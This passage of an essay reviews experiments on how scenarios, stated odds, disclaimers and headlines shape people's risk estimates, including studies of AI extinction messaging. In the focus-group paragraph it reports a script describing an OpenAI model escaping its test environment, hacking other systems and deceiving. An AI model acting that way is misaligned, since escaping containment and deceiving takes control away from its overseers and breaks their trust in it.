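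As Grice would expect, some of these students may have taken plain "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, because the other option mentioned feminism. When Tversky and Kahneman changed it to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent still made the error. Asking for numbers of people reduced errors more. In a question about a health survey, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When the question asked how many men out of 100 fit each description, 25 per cent gave a higher number for the men who fit both conditions. Other researchers have replicated the Linda result many times, though they still argue about how much the wording matters.

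The study closest to published scenarios used 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The first group's average was 0.14 per cent, and the second's was 0.47 per cent. In a similar comparison, students gave a 2.2 per cent chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than a thousand people, and a 3.1 per cent chance to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

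Each analyst saw only one version, so none of them contradicted himself, but the two averages can't both be right, and the study doesn't show which was wrong. Analysts who read the short version may not have thought of Poland. If so, the longer version corrected an underestimate by reminding its readers of a way relations could break down. A writer who presents an improbable scenario usually hopes to do this, and some investors may have learned from the Citrini memo in this way. But a correction and an exaggeration feel the same to the reader, and each added step makes the whole story less probable, as the ten choices behind Sable's plot did.

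### Printing the odds

Printing a probability next to a story may keep the story from distorting people's estimates. Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009) tested this in two studies of forecasts about dangers such as terrorist attacks. Without a narrative, people used the stated probability whether or not they were good with numbers. When the forecast included a narrative, the more numerate readers relied on the probability and the less numerate relied on the story. The engineer should still print "one in 200" on her leaflet, but it will be least helpful to readers who struggle most with numbers, so she probably needs to add a plain sentence for them, such as "we do not expect this to happen".

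Probabilities can also improve decisions. In 2012 Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to decide each night whether to pay for salting the roads. Participants who saw the chance of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. They also had practice, because they learned each time whether the road had frozen, and people can't get that kind of practice with extinction forecasts.

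Advocates sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that a numerical range reduced people's trust in a figure and its source only slightly, while a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. This supports Hubinger's habit of giving a number, but it does not prove that the habit works for forecasts, because the figures in the study were mostly statistics about the present, such as unemployment.

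### Offering several scenarios

Experiments give little support to planners' common advice to show readers more than one scenario so that they don't become attached to any of them. Schnaars and Topol (1987) had people forecast sales and found no sign that multiple scenarios made the forecasts more accurate or the forecasters less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that readers of conflicting scenarios gave wider ranges for what might happen, as they should, but also felt more confident in their forecasts, perhaps because reading more made them feel better informed.

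Alternatives seem to work better when people have to think them through themselves. Hirt and Markman (1995) found that students who explained why a different outcome might occur were less swayed by the first outcome they had considered, as long as the alternative was plausible. But when Philip Tetlock had political experts work through a range of scenarios in detail, they raised their estimates for one future after another until the total came to well over 100 per cent, and the most open-minded experts were the most susceptible to this.

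Suppose an office gives householders separate, vivid accounts of a dam failure, a slow leak, a dry year and an ordinary spring. A reader might assign them probabilities of 20, 30, 30 and 60 per cent, which add up to 140. The office can prevent this by printing probabilities that total 100. The developers of the four climate pathways gave no probabilities, and many researchers settled on the highest pathway.

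### Labels and disclaimers

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) gave students a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Readers who became absorbed in it were more inclined to agree with beliefs the story suggested, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. Labelling it as fiction instead of fact made no difference. Appel and Maleckar (2012) labelled a text as fiction, nonfiction or fake, and only the fake label made it less persuasive. Braddock and Dillard (2016) pooled the available experiments on persuasive stories and found little difference between fictional and factual ones.

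Readers can be reasonable to learn facts from fiction. The word "fiction" means only that these particular events didn't happen, and a novel can still be accurate about how hospitals work. But readers also absorb mistakes. Marsh and Fazio (2006) put false statements about the world into short stories, and students later repeated them as answers to general knowledge questions. Warning the students in advance that the stories contained errors didn't help. Asking them to press a key whenever they noticed an error reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

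Unlike a fiction label, the Citrini memo's label, "a scenario, not a prediction", gives readers information about what its writers expected. These experiments don't show that the label failed, but they suggest that one sentence at the top won't stop readers from absorbing a story's general claims, such as that AI spending deprives households of income. Those claims were the part the memo's writers wanted people to take seriously.

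### Frightening messages about the climate and Covid-19

Feinberg and Willer (2011) gave 97 undergraduates an article about global warming that ended either with devastation or with possible solutions. Students who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming after the bleak ending. The sample was small and the effect depended on what the students already believed, so the study does not prove that frightening messages backfire, although people often cite it as proof.

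A far larger test, by Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), had more mixed results. It tried eleven climate messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A bleak message designed to arouse negative emotions increased information sharing the most, by about 12 percentage points. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it the most, but only by about 2 points. The bleak message also made people do less of a tedious task that funded tree planting. So an advocate who judges a bleak scenario by how widely it spreads may overestimate its effect on what people believe and do.

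Kreps and Kriner (2020) tested how more than 6,000 Americans responded to Covid-19 projections in five survey experiments. Playing down a model's uncertainty could increase short-term support for relying on it, but a later reversal in the projections could cancel the benefit or reduce trust in scientists. Imperial's epidemiologists hadn't reversed their projections, but they suffered from appearing to when officials overlooked that their lower figure assumed a lockdown.

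### Headlines and dates about AI

Lennard's complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's existing harms is partly a claim about readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested that claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation), or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content.

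The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The question was how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" the harm, so it mixed possibility with likelihood. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and measured capability, likelihood and impact separately in later experiments. When they used a ten-point scale for capability, the increase was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

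The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. Participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower in the second experiment, but not in the third. Whatever they had read, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make readers worry less about other harms. The experiments didn't test whether extinction takes up parliamentary time that would otherwise go to other subjects, which is also part of Lennard's complaint.

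Early dates may frighten people less than advocates expect. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug*, told some of 2,440 American adults that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned or more supportive of retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The researchers suggest that people may have found that date more credible, though they didn't measure credibility. They ran the survey in March 2024, and 2026 would probably sound less far-fetched to people who have used recent coding agents. Still, the experiment gives little reason to think that an early year in a title, like the one in *AI 2027*, alarms people by itself.

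### Numbers about AI

People change their expectations in response to a bare number. For *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) collected 4,144 survey responses from full-time workers in the United States and Japan. They told one group that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14 per cent of current jobs, and told another group 47 per cent. Workers in both countries revised their own estimates. Americans who came to expect more replacement also expected weaker demand for labour in the short term.

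The statement that influenced these workers omitted most of the original conditions. The original studies estimated how many jobs were "exposed" to automation, and the 14 per cent was the lowest of several scenarios. Aoki and colleagues changed "exposed" to "replaced" because they thought workers would interpret "exposed" in different ways, though they acknowledge that "replaced" may sound more negative. They also left out the studies' names and any date. They had sensible reasons for simplifying, much as a journalist does, but the result suggests that readers will use a number even without the information they need to interpret it.

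A stated probability can also reassure people. In AI Impacts' informal poll *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or severe disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent kept it the same. The argument from expert opinion, that experts gave extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", was the least effective at raising estimates. A commenter noted that participants' initial estimates averaged 24 per cent, with a median of 11, so many of them may have moved down towards the experts. If that is right, Hubinger's 10 per cent would alarm people who had never considered the question and calm those who had already picked a higher number. Both would be reasonable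 responses to learning what an expert thinks.

When AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument in the first round, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose by only about 1.3 per cent on average. So a reply printed beside a scenario may reduce its influence more than a disclaimer does. But the first round had only 40 people, and readers may have lowered their estimates because they saw a list of objections, without judging how good the objections were.

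### Persuasive is not the same as believed

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans to compare eighteen short messages about AI. Each person answered fifteen questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that extinction is an ineffective theme for engaging the public.

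The method can't support such a strong conclusion, because it ranks messages against each other. One theme would come last even if people found all eighteen compelling. The method also doesn't measure belief. AI Impacts included a control argument that said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People rated it the third most compelling argument for AI risk, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates of that risk. An advocate who chooses the most compelling message in a poll may therefore learn little about what her listeners will come to believe.

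Trust in the speaker matters too, and it varies with politics. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which Americans gave moment-by-moment reactions to messages about AI. In July, a script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants hadn't heard of it. Many were horrified, and catastrophes that had seemed like scaremongering now seemed plausible to them.

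That result is suggestive, but Engagious gives no sample size and changed other parts of the script too, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. A real incident is also better evidence than an executive's warning, so people were right to give it more weight, provided the script described it accurately. Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, the adviser with ten minutes to brief a senator has less to gain by disguising her main fear, because she may not need the senator to share it.

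### Newcomers and experts

The audience at a book talk was more like the people who choose to read extinction stories. In March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes discussing common objections raised by Greg Kestin, a physicist, before taking audience questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the survey answers of 89 people from before and after the event. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

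| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and most people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the talk's effect. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. There was no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. The speaker also co-wrote the paper. None of these problems easily explains why newcomers changed their answers most, although only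 two of the ten experts changed theirs at all.

Newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between changed estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs with greater clarity. They may be right, but Kuhn and Sniezek's readers also became more confident after reading scenarios that contradicted each other, so rising confidence is weak evidence of a better understanding of the question.

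The same pattern appears when people write the scenario themselves. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a person and an AI write a story about that person's life after some event. They tested it in two preregistered experiments, one on cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and one on satellite cyberattacks (894). In the first, one group wrote for about six minutes about waiting 14 months to see a specialist. For comparison, a second group read a ready-made story on the same broad subject, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

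Writing made the danger feel closer than reading did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move a typical reader from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. Support for policy rose by 0.54 for satellites but by only 0.16 for science funding. Part of the difference may come from the comparison stories, since the satellite readers got an account of the same kind of attack, while the science readers got a different story, about a girl whose cancer was cured. For science funding, writing had a larger effect on how close the danger felt among people who knew little about the subject (0.55) than among those who knew more (0.16).

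Ashkinaze and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups, so their results are much firmer than those from the Harvard talk. But people can feel close to a danger without thinking it probable. An invented account of one's own delayed cancer appointment would feel close however unlikely the delay was. Citizens may need such help to care about remote problems, but a campaigner could also use it to make a one-in-a-thousand danger feel imminent, even if everything the participant wrote was labelled as a story.

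### From elections and diseases to AI catastrophe

Carroll's students already knew a lot about Carter and Ford, and pollsters were publishing the odds. Few people know as much about superintelligence, and their estimates seem less firm. In the AI Impacts poll, before reading any argument, people gave substantially lower estimates when they chose from buttons showing ranges than when they used other formats. If the answer format can change an estimate, a well-told story probably can too. But trying to imagine Sherman's hard-to-picture disease made it seem less likely, so a scenario's effect may depend on how easily readers can picture it, and a pandemic is easier to picture than microscopic machines made of diamond.

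People with settled views are much harder to persuade. In one project, sceptics about AI risk and people concerned about it spent weeks looking for the sources of their disagreement. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's went from 25 to 20 per cent. Experts at the Harvard talk also barely changed their views. The risk of misleading people with a scenario the speaker does not believe is therefore greatest among newcomers. They may be right to change their minds more, since they have more to learn, but they are also the least able to supply a missing condition or notice that "could" has become "will". Axios reports that Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views as millions of people discovered that AI researchers calculate odds of extinction, so newcomers are now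 a large part of the audience.

Most of these studies also measured opinions within minutes of reading. Investors had a night to think about the Citrini memo, and legislators have months to think about a briefing. In those months, legislators will forget caveats, which would make a scenario more misleading, and hear objections, which would make it less so. Experiments that end after a few minutes can't show which effect is larger.

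None of the AI studies described here compared the same scenario with and without its author's odds. It would not be hard to give one group of readers the Citrini memo as published, a second group the memo with "we put this at 10 to 15 per cent" in the first line, and a third group the memo with an equally detailed optimistic scenario. Researchers could then ask everyone how likely the crisis was and how likely the memo's authors thought it was, and ask again a month later. Readers' estimates of what the authors thought would show whether they had been misled about the authors, even if nobody ever learns the true odds of the crisis.
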